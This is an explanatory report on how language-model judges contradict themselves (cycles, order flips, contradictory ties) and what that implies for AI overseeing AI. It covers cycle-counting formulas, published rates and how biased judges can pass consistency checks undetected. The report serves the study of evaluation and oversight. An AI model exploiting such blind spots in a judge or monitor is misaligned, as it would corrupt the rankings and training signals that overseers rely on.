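# Transitivity failures in language model judges and what they imply for AI overseeing AI

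## Model judges and the assumption that their verdicts form a ranking

A model judge is a language model that assesses outputs, usually those of other language models. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a name from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compare chat assistants' answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. GPT-4 agreed with the human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

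The method spread quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language processing conferences. Fewer than 1% of papers used a model judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation, and only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against people. LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents, surveyed organisations in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of those that evaluated their agents, 53.3% used model judges and 59.8% used human review. Most respondents already worked on agents, so the share using model judges is probably lower across industry at large.

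### Formats

A judge's prompt contains a question, one or more answers, and an instruction about what to return. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes three settings. In the pointwise setting, the judge receives one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 9. In the pairwise setting, it receives two answers together and either picks the better one or scores both. In the listwise setting, it receives many answers at once and can rank them. Evaluators sometimes add a reference solution or a rubric (a written list of criteria) to the prompt.

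Pairwise judging needs only a simple prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used the one from AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark for instruction following. It labels the two outputs "m" and "M" and instructs the judge to reply with only the label of the better one. Since a language model computes a probability for each token it might write next, the evaluator can also measure how strong the judge's preference is. A probability of 0.9 on "m" indicates a stronger preference than 0.55.

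Scores can always be sorted into a ranking, and a ranked list already is one, but pairwise verdicts may not form a ranking. Evaluators still use pairwise verdicts, for two reasons that Zheng and colleagues gave early on. A judge that scores answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them, and absolute scores are likely to change more than comparisons do when the judge model is replaced. Some evidence supports the first reason, at least for strong judges. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate with pairwise choices and 88.0% accurate with separate scores. Smaller judges often did better with separate scores.

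### Cycles and rankings

A model judge might compare three answers to the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Answer A is two lines of instructions: blot the stain, rinse it with cold water, and wash the shirt. Answer B recommends dish soap with hydrogen peroxide and warns that peroxide can bleach coloured cloth, but places this advice within four paragraphs on the chemistry of tannins. Answer C gives the same recipe briefly, with quantities but without the warning. The judge might prefer A to B because a reader can act on A at once, B to C because B includes the warning, and C to A because cold water alone often fails. Each verdict is defensible, but together they form a cycle and violate transitivity, the property that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C.

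If this judge is used to pick the best of the three answers, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons and is always the answer left out of the first one. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C are compared first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A are compared first, C wins and then loses to B.

If a judge gives a strict verdict, with no ties, on every pair from a finite set of answers, the verdicts form a ranking if and only if they contain no cycle. A ranking can't contain a cycle because every verdict points down the list, and a series of steps down never returns to its start. Conversely, if there are no cycles, we can build a ranking. We start from any answer, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Without cycles, we never visit an answer twice, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. We put that answer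 first, remove it from the set, and repeat with the rest.

Checking every set of three answers is enough to tell whether a judge's verdicts form a ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three answers. Ties can also rule out a ranking. If a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, no ranking fits, even though the strict verdicts contain no cycle.

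### Scores behind the verdicts

Evaluators rarely want only an order. They want to know how much better one model is than another, and they have verdicts from many questions that do not all agree. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item a single score and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

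Here a and b are the scores of A and B. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and A should win about 73% of the time. If a third item, C, has a score of −0.5, B should also beat C about 73% of the time, and A should beat C about 88% of the time. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same scores on a larger scale: P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the ratings. One Bradley–Terry unit equals about 174 Elo points. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

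Transitivity is built into the formula. If A is more likely than not to beat B, then a is larger than b, and if b is also larger than c, then a is larger than c. When the model is fitted to a judge that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts an even chance for every pair. Three equally good answers would produce the same output, even though this judge gave the same firm verdict on each pair every time.

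A single cycle does not refute the Bradley–Terry model, though, because the model only gives the probability of each verdict. A judge whose choices follow it perfectly will still produce some cycles by chance, most often among answers with similar scores.

### Asking in both orders

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer first, and judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, which is called position bias. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared an answer by GPT-3.5 with one by Vicuna-13B, an open model. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's answer as more detailed and superior when it came first, but chose Vicuna's when the order was reversed.

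Position bias alone can produce a cycle. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, and an evaluator shows it A before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle and carry no information about the answers' quality.

Swapping the order of two answers can expose position bias that repeating the same prompt does not. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, gave 100 pairs of answers to four small open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download), with randomness in the output switched off. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, while repeating the prompt in the same order changed none. Larger and newer judges generally do better but still show some bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins for one position departed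 from one half. The figure ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, and was 0.083 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

Careful evaluators therefore ask the judge about each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Wang and colleagues average the scores from the two orders when the judge scores both answers in one prompt. Picking the order at random for each question takes fewer calls, and the bias should cancel over many questions, but some may remain. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When they used both orders, with two calls for each, they found no cycle among the models' overall win rates. When they kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

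Asking the judge about each pair twice doubles the work, which already grows quickly with the number of models. A round robin, in which every model meets every other, has 190 pairs for 20 models, so asking twice takes 380 prompts for every test question.

### Three uses

AlpacaEval ranks models by having a judge compare each one with a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and sorting them by how often they win. This assumes that a model which beats the baseline more often is also better than the models ranked below it, although the judge never compared them directly. Other leaderboards fit ratings to the results of many different pairings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such test, GDPval-AA v2.1, in which a panel of judges compares models' work on 220 tasks and the results become Elo ratings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600 points because the Elo formula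 constrains only the differences between ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind a well-known set of leaderboards based on human votes, includes an example that fits a Bradley–Terry model. All of these methods assume that one number can represent a model's quality against every opponent.

AI feedback means training a model on preferences from a model instead of from people. Typically, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and developers use the verdicts to train a reward model, which scores any answer with a single number. They then train the original model to write answers that score higher. Because each answer gets a single number, the reward model's scores always form a ranking. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the scores must disagree with at least one of those verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*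 (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a judge can also supply the reward itself during training, or pick the best of several answers when a model is in use.

Debate is an oversight method for questions that a judge would find hard to settle alone. Two models argue for opposing answers and can point out flaws in each other's cases, and a human or model judge decides which side has won. A single debate between two answers needs only one verdict, not a ranking. Overseers assume that verdicts form a ranking when they have three or more candidate answers and must combine the verdicts of several debates into one conclusion. Developers can also make this assumption when they train debaters on their wins and losses, if they turn those results into a single measure of argument quality.

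A judge whose verdicts contain cycles is not necessarily a bad judge, because coherence (freedom from contradiction among its own verdicts) differs from accuracy (agreement with the truth or with some stated reference). A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle among answers of different lengths, but it is nearly useless. A judge that is right wherever the difference is clear, and guesses on near-ties, will produce cycles among the near-ties and may still serve most purposes well. How much a cycle matters for oversight presumably depends on where it falls and on what people do with the verdicts.

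## What counts as an inconsistent verdict, and how it is measured

Researchers call a judge inconsistent for at least five faults. It may change its verdict when two answers swap places. Its strict verdicts may form a cycle, or its ties may contradict its other verdicts. Over many repetitions, its probabilities of preferring one answer to another may not fit any ranking of the answers. Its scores may also disagree with its pairwise choices. A judge can have some of these faults without the others, so a figure for "inconsistency" means little unless we know which fault it counts and how often a judge guessing at random would show it.

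### Order flips

An order flip involves only two answers. In Sage, their test suite for judges, Feng and colleagues record a verdict as 1 if the judge prefers the answer shown first, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 if it declares a tie. A stable judge gives opposite numbers when the answers swap places. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which a judge fails to do this, so a win in one order and a tie in the other also counts as a flip. Sage makes one call per order and leaves the model's default randomness on, so the measure reflects random variation in verdicts as well as position bias. A judge that chose a winner at random would score 0.5 on average, and one that always chose the answer shown first would score 1.

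How evaluators treat a flip affects every other measure. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count it as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues average the judge's probabilities from the two orders. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small open-weight models which of two homeless households, or of two emergency patients, should get priority. They showed each pair only once, in random order, so they couldn't detect flips, and any position bias shows up as cycles instead. If an evaluator always showed first whichever answer came earlier on some list, a judge that always picked the first answer would reproduce that list as a ranking with no cycles, and the bias would be completely hidden.

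### Counting cycles

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard method for counting cycles. It counts cycles of three items, which they called circular triads. Three is the natural size to count because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, as the previous section showed.

Their formula needs only the number of wins of each answer. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. In a cycle, each answer beats one. So we can count the coherent triples by taking each answer in turn and counting the pairs of answers that it beat. If answer i has s_i wins, there are C(s_i,2) such pairs, where C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2. The remaining triples are cycles:

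T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s_i,2)

Suppose that, among five answers, A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The win counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Of the 10 triples, 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 are coherent, so the number of cycles, T, is 2. The cycles are B, C, E and B, D, E. Both depend on E's win over B, and reversing that verdict gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest number of cycles that n items allow. T_max equals n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. For five answers T_max is 5, so the example's two cycles give ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

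That is close to what guessing would achieve. Three coin-flip verdicts have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a guessing judge has a cycle rate of 25%. With five items, this means 2.5 cycles on average and an expected ζ of 0.5. With 30 items, the expected ζ for guessing is only about 0.1, according to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018). It falls because T_max shrinks as a share of all triples, from half with five items towards a quarter as the number of items grows. Pokharel and colleagues show that for long lists ζ therefore approaches 1 − 4r, where r is the cycle rate. A guessing judge's expected ζ is then close to 0, which means it is almost as incoherent as a judge can be.

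The cycle rate is easier to compare between studies, but it depends on the answers as well as the judge. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and the items' scores are evenly spaced. Each item added to the end of the list creates many triples whose scores are far apart, and the judge almost never gets those wrong. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the expected cycle rate then shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of items. A low rate may therefore just mean that the set contained few close pairs.

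Evaluators can estimate the rate without a full round robin. If the judge sees a random 40% of pairs, about 6.4% of triples (0.4 cubed) have all three verdicts, and the share of cycles among those is an unbiased estimate. Checking that each answer in a ranking beats the next is no substitute, because any set of strict verdicts, however many cycles it contains, has at least one ranking that passes. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) restates this old theorem.

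*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) compares Kendall and Babington Smith's test, which counts cyclic triples, with one that pools information from all the comparisons. The older test has limited power to detect that a set of comparisons does not fit a single scale, because it checks for discrepancies one triple at a time. A small number of cycles is therefore only modest evidence that the verdicts reflect a single scale.

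### Ties and just-noticeable differences

If the judge can declare ties, each verdict has three possible values and a triple has 27 possible patterns. Of these, 13 fit a ranking with ties and 14 do not:

- two are strict cycles;
- six have one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C;
- six have two ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

Xu and colleagues also list 14 patterns, but two of them are coherent as printed (B beats both A and C, and A either beats or ties with C). *TrustJudge* uses "circular inconsistency" for the first two groups, so most patterns with that label contain a tie.

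The two-tie pattern need not be a fault. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) dealt with the same problem in economics, where the usual theory assumed that indifference is transitive. That assumption requires people to notice every difference in utility, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Any just-noticeable difference above zero has this effect. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the usual theory as an idealisation that sets this difference to zero.

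A sensible judge could work the same way. Suppose it judges quality accurately but names a winner only when the gap exceeds 1 point. If A, B and C are worth 1.6, 0.8 and 0 points, it ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. It can never produce the other eight patterns, because if A beats B by more than 1 point and B beats C by more than 1, then A beats C by more than 2 and the judge must prefer A. A study that counts all 14 patterns together therefore mixes six that careful use of ties can produce with eight that it can't, at least if the judge has a single scale and a fixed threshold.

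Position bias can create the same pattern. Suppose a judge ranks answers correctly but gives a bonus of 1 point to whichever comes first. An answer then wins in both orders only if it is better by more than 1 point. If the evaluator records a tie whenever the verdict flips with the order, the bonus acts as a just-noticeable difference. The data will contain two-tie contradictions even though the judge never declared a tie and its underlying ranking is correct. Wang, Song and colleagues found that most of the contradictions in their data involved ties, and their baseline method records flips as ties.

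When a judge uses several criteria, just-noticeable differences can also lead to strict cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with boxes of Christmas ornaments, which can be adapted to answers. Suppose a judge rates accuracy, clarity and completeness, ignores gaps of 1 point or less, and prefers the answer that is noticeably better on some criterion. A gets 2, 1 and 0 points on the three criteria, B gets 0, 2 and 1, and C gets 1, 0 and 2. A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on completeness. The judge ignores every other gap because it is only 1 point. Each answer totals 3 points, so a judge that added up the points would call them equal.

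The definition of a tie can greatly change the results. The judges in Xu and colleagues' main experiment did not declare ties, so the researchers counted any preference probability from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three similar models, this rule raised the share of contradictory triples from 2.86% to 8.45%.

The unit of counting can also change the reported rate. Wang, Song and colleagues report the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one contradiction. A set of four contains four triples, and one inconsistent triple makes the whole set count as contradictory. Coin-flip verdicts without ties would make 25% of triples contradictory, but 62.5% of sets of four and 88% of sets of five. Allowing ties also changes the maximum number of inconsistent triples. Four answers can have at most two cyclic triples without ties, but with ties all four triples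 can be inconsistent, as *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows. Evaluators who allow ties therefore can't use the original formula for this maximum, T_max.

### Distance from a ranking

Sage's second measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The judge compares six answers to the same question, taking each of the 15 possible pairs in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts.

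This number depends heavily on order flips. In any ranking, A stands in the same relation to B whichever comes first in the prompt, so the two verdicts on a pair must be opposite numbers. If the pair has an order flip, they are not, and at least one of them must change. Each pair has its own two verdicts, so no single change can repair two flips. The violation score is therefore at least the number of flipped pairs, which is 15 times the instability:

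weak total order violation ≥ 15 × intra-pair instability

This holds for every question, so it also holds for averages over questions. When both of Sage's measures are high, the second therefore does not independently confirm the first. Only the amount by which the second measure exceeds the bound reflects anything other than flips.

A contradiction among verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped adds at least 2 to the excess, because repairing it means changing at least one of those verdicts in both orders. On Sage's harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's published averages were 0.250 for instability and 4.079 for the violation score. The bound is therefore 3.75 and the excess about 0.33, so at most about one question in six contained such a contradiction.

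### When verdicts are probabilities

If a judge prefers A to B in 70% of calls, a single call only samples its preference. We can then ask whether the probabilities are transitive. Let p(A,B) be the probability that the judge prefers A to B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least one half as well. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model fixes p(A,C) exactly, because it requires the odds of A against C to equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C.

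Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.7. If p(A,C) is 0.4, the judge violates even the weak condition. If it is 0.6, the judge satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one. If it is 0.75, the judge satisfies both but does not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires about 0.845.

A judge that fits the model exactly can still produce cycles often by chance. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845 and independent draws, about 15% of samples of three verdicts are cycles. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *Transitivity of preferences (2011)* reconsiders the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on intransitive choice and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking.

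Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test the probabilities directly. They show a model each pair many times, using four prompt wordings and presenting the items in both orders. They then rank the items in each triple by overall win rate and measure how far p(A,C) falls short of the strong condition. In the example above, the shortfall is 0.1 when p(A,C) is 0.6 and 0.3 when it is 0.4. The mean deficit is the average shortfall over all triples. Chance alone would produce some shortfalls in a finite sample, so they compare the result with simulated data from a judge with a single ordering.

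Strong stochastic transitivity is a useful test because a broad family of models, including Bradley–Terry, implies it. In these models, the judge gives each item a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score, and picks the item with the higher total. A violation too large to be due to chance therefore rules out a single scale with this kind of noise, but the judge may still be switching between several latent orderings, each internally consistent.

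Xu and colleagues' soft non-transitivity deviation measures how far a judge's preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair in a triple, it uses the model to predict the preference probability from those of the other two pairs. It then compares the prediction with the observed probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The deviation is the average of the three divergences. Unlike a count of cycles, it distinguishes a judge that barely prefers C to A from one that is certain of it.

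The name is misleading because a judge can be perfectly transitive and still score high. Xu and colleagues give an example of a "subtle violation" in which GPT-4-Turbo beats GPT-4o 50% of the time, GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time. The model predicts 68% for the last pairing. But 72% is higher than both of the other win rates, so the three satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

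Confident judges score especially badly on this measure. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.99. These preferences are transitive, but because A and B do equally well against C, the Bradley–Terry model rates them as equally good and predicts a probability of 0.5 between them. With natural logarithms, the judge's deviation is 0.13, within the range of 0.11 to 0.14 that Xu and colleagues report for GPT-4-Turbo. The deviation measures how poorly the Bradley–Terry model fits, which matters to anyone who uses that model for ratings, but it can't show on its own that preferences are intransitive.

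### Scores against choices

A judge may also score two answers separately and then prefer the lower-scoring one in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues call the share of such conflicts the conflict ratio. They also count cases where the scores differ but the judge declares a tie, and cases where the scores are equal but it picks a winner.

The last case can arise from rounding alone. If two answers deserve 4.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, both get a 4, and a judge that correctly prefers the first produces a conflict. If scores were spread evenly over the five points and answers were paired at random, a fifth of all pairs would have equal scores, and every strict choice among them would count as a conflict. Reversals, where the answer with the lower score wins, are better evidence that the judge applies different standards in the two formats.

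If a judge scores each answer separately and each answer keeps its score, ranking the answers by score can't produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues warn that turning scores into pairwise verdicts may introduce new kinds of non-transitivity. This can happen if the judge rescores an answer for every comparison, or if the evaluator treats close scores as ties, which brings back Luce's problem.

### Coherence and accuracy

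If the answers have a true ranking, every cycle contains at least one wrong verdict. Feng and colleagues argue from this that their violation score sets a lower limit on the number of wrong verdicts. The argument is sound where a true ranking exists, but the actual number can be far higher than this limit.

We can see how loose by assuming that each verdict is independently wrong with probability e. Let the true order be A, B, C. A cycle can arise in two ways, as Pokharel and colleagues note in a proof about Bradley–Terry judges. The judge may get only A against C wrong, or it may get that pair right and both of the others wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

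P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

At e = 0.1, 9% of triples are cycles and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% contain an error, so about two thirds of the triples with an error contain no cycle. If the true ranking is A, B, C and the judge's only error is to prefer B to A, its verdicts form the consistent ranking B, A, C. The formula also gives the same result for e and 1 − e, so a judge that is wrong 90% of the time has the same cycle rate as one that is wrong 10% of the time. A judge that is always wrong produces no cycles, because it reverses the true ranking.

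Judges probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on distant ones, so a check for cycles misses more of their errors. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but only 2% of the time on A against C, then 37% of triples contain an error and only 5% are cycles. The check would catch about one faulty triple in seven.

Real judges' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a bias that affects one verdict tends to affect others in the same direction. The table compares three useless judges, assuming that length is unrelated to quality. The second and third columns of figures assume that cycles are measured with one call per pair, showing the two answers in random order, and that flips are measured by judging each pair in both orders. In the last two columns, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the pair is a tie.

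| Judge | Wrong verdicts (single call) | Order flips | Cycles (single call) | Strict cycles (both orders) | Any contradiction (both orders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 59% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three judges are wrong equally often. Every measure detects inconsistency in the first judge, but its contradiction rate ranges from 3% to 59% depending on the definition. The second looks perfectly coherent once the evaluator turns flips into ties, because every pair becomes a tie. The third judge, which always picks the longer answer, passes every test even though five out of six of its triples contain an error.

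Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. Xu and colleagues found that position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons for more than 96% of instructions. Yet when they averaged the two orders and dropped the tie band, the share of cycles was below 2% in all four sets of models they tested. They suspect that averaging removed the position bias but left other consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and that these produced transitive verdicts.

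## How often model judges contradict themselves

Published rates of intransitivity in model judges run from zero to 67%. Most of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted, though some judges are also more coherent than others. When a judge must name a winner and only strict cycles count (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the rate is usually below 5% of triples, whereas guessing would give 25%. The highest figures are the share of answer sets with at least one inconsistent triple, and some also count contradictory ties. Order flips, in which a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap positions, are far more common than strict cycles.

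### Close and distant models

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models, as judges on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. To vary the difficulty, they chose four trios of models by their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The trio with the most widely spaced win rates was GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%) and Mistral-7B (14.7%). The closest was Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) and an early version of GPT-4 (22.1%). Within each trio, the three models' answers to each instruction formed one triple. For each pair of answers, they averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation.

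GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 3.98% of instructions with the widely spaced trio and on 8.45% with the closest. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, whichever trio it judged. Those rates are close to the 25% expected from coin flips only by coincidence, because they include contradictory ties and the 25% does not. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose answers by their position, so averaging the two orders left many of its probabilities near one half, which the researchers counted as ties. Without the tie band, as the previous section noted, its rate stays below 2% with every trio.

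GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself more often when the models it was comparing were closer in quality, under either method of counting. Counting only strict cycles, it had 2 among the 805 instructions for the widely spaced trio and 23 for the closest. Xu and colleagues then examined every possible trio from a pool of 20 models and found that contradictions were most common when the models' win rates were nearly equal. This comparison probably understates how strongly cycles are concentrated among near-tied answers, because two models with the same win rate can give answers of very different quality to a particular instruction.

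### Cycles within one article

Testing only one triple per instruction can't show whether cycles are spread evenly or concentrated in a few hard cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used 30 articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Each article had summaries from eight systems, giving 28 pairs and 56 triples. Four judges compared every pair three times on each of four qualities: coherence (whether the summary's sentences fit together), consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The judges could not declare ties.

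On coherence, the mean cycle rate ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, yet between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. On fluency, two thirds of the articles had at least one cycle for one judge. Gupta and Kumar conclude that low averages hide widespread inconsistency, and they recommend that evaluators report both the mean cycle rate and the share of articles with at least one cycle.

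Much of the contrast, however, arises because each article has 56 triples, any of which could be cyclic. If every triple were cyclic with the same probability r, independently of the others, the share of articles with at least one cycle would be 1 − (1 − r)^56. At r = 0.8%, this is 36%. The table compares that prediction with the results for coherence.

| Judge | Mean cycle rate | Articles with a cycle, predicted | Articles with a cycle, observed | Most cycles in one article |
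|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% | 8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% | 17 |

Llama-3.1-70B's cycles affected about as many articles as expected by chance, and GPT-4o-mini's affected only slightly fewer. With 30 articles, neither difference is large enough to show clustering. Qwen-2.5-72B's cycles did cluster on certain articles, and Mistral-Small-3.1's clustered even more, affecting 15 articles compared with about 27 if they had been spread evenly.

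Cycles cluster to some extent even if no article is unusually hard, because each verdict belongs to several triples. If a judge ranks eight summaries correctly but reverses its verdict on the first and the last, that one error creates six cycles. Mistral's worst article had far more, with 17 of the 20 cycles possible for eight summaries. Guessing would produce 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so Mistral's verdicts on that article were no more consistent than coin flips. The article accounted for about a quarter of all Mistral's cycles on coherence.

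Gupta and Kumar also conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. That may hold for their other measure, which uses scores to estimate how uncertain a judgment is, but their mean cycle rates vary more between judges than between criteria. The judges' averages across the four criteria range from 1.6% (Llama) to 3.5% (Mistral), while the criteria's averages across the four judges range from 2.1% (relevance) to 2.9% (fluency).

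Position bias may have affected all of these rates by creating some cycles or hiding others. The study made 40,320 pairwise calls, which is exactly 30 articles × 28 pairs × 3 repetitions × 4 judges × 4 criteria. That leaves no calls for repeating the comparisons with the order reversed.

### Long answers

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found higher rates of intransitivity for long answers to open-ended questions. Three judges each compared every pair of answers three times, and each judge's majority choice counted as its verdict. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

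These figures may use a different denominator from the ones above. Jahan and colleagues classify a triple as "not testable" if the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. This happens when B has beaten both A and C, which is their example, or has lost to both. If they excluded all such triples, a judge guessing at random would produce cycles in 50% of the triples counted, not 25%.

We can correct for this if we assume that the labels A, B and C had nothing to do with quality. Every cycle is testable, but a coherent triple is testable only when B ranks in the middle, which happens a third of the time. A judge with a cycle rate of r over all triples would then show a rate of 3r/(1 + 2r) among the testable ones. Inverting this formula converts the three published figures to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. The first two are close to the range that Gupta and Kumar found. The paper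 doesn't state its denominator, so this is only a plausible reading.

The difference between the judges' violation rates is large on either reading, but the judges were almost equally accurate. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%, although Gemini's violation rate was more than three times as high.

### Ties and sets of answers

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues used 580 questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, two collections of test questions for chat models, with answers from a wide range of models. Their baseline method records a tie when the judge's verdict flips after the two answers swap order. Their rates are the percentage of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one contradiction.

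The headline figure of 15.22% is the share of sets of five in which Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself. On sets of four, its rate was 7.23%. GPT-4o had higher rates, 24.33% on sets of five and 11.70% on sets of four, and the small Llama-3.2-3B contradicted itself in 54.69% of sets of five. The highest rate was 64%, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, compared with 37% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

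A contradictory set of four contains between one and four contradictory triples, so if 7.23% of sets are contradictory, between 1.8% and 7.2% of triples are. For GPT-4o, the range is 2.9% to 11.7%. The low ends are similar to the rates in the summary study, even though Wang and colleagues count contradictions involving ties and Gupta and Kumar had no ties to count.

Ties also dominate in the most recent study, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026). Six small judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, compared texts written by people. These were 200 excerpts from school reading material, which the judges compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays. Brocai and Becker asked about each pair in both orders, counted a pair as a tie if the verdict flipped, and reported the types of contradiction separately.

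None of the six judges produced a strict cycle on either collection. Contradictions with one tie made up at most 4.9% of triples, while those with two ties made up between 3.6% and 29.3%. Gemma-3-4B had the highest rates, and it flipped on 78% of the pairs of reading excerpts and 66% of the pairs of essays. Across all judges and both collections, the contradiction rate had a correlation of 0.93 with the flip rate, so the two mostly measured the same thing. As the previous section explained, a judge with a correct ranking and a fixed position bias would also produce this pattern.

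The cycle rates of zero come from small samples. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 243 triples for the reading excerpts and 225 for the essays. A judge with a true cycle rate of 1% would have a fair chance of showing no cycles in a sample of that size.

### Order flips and the distance from a ranking

Order flips are the main source of incoherence in judges tested on Sage, a test suite by Feng and colleagues with 650 questions and six answers to each. On the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. On the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a judge has to tell apart several attempts by one model, as it does when supplying feedback for training.

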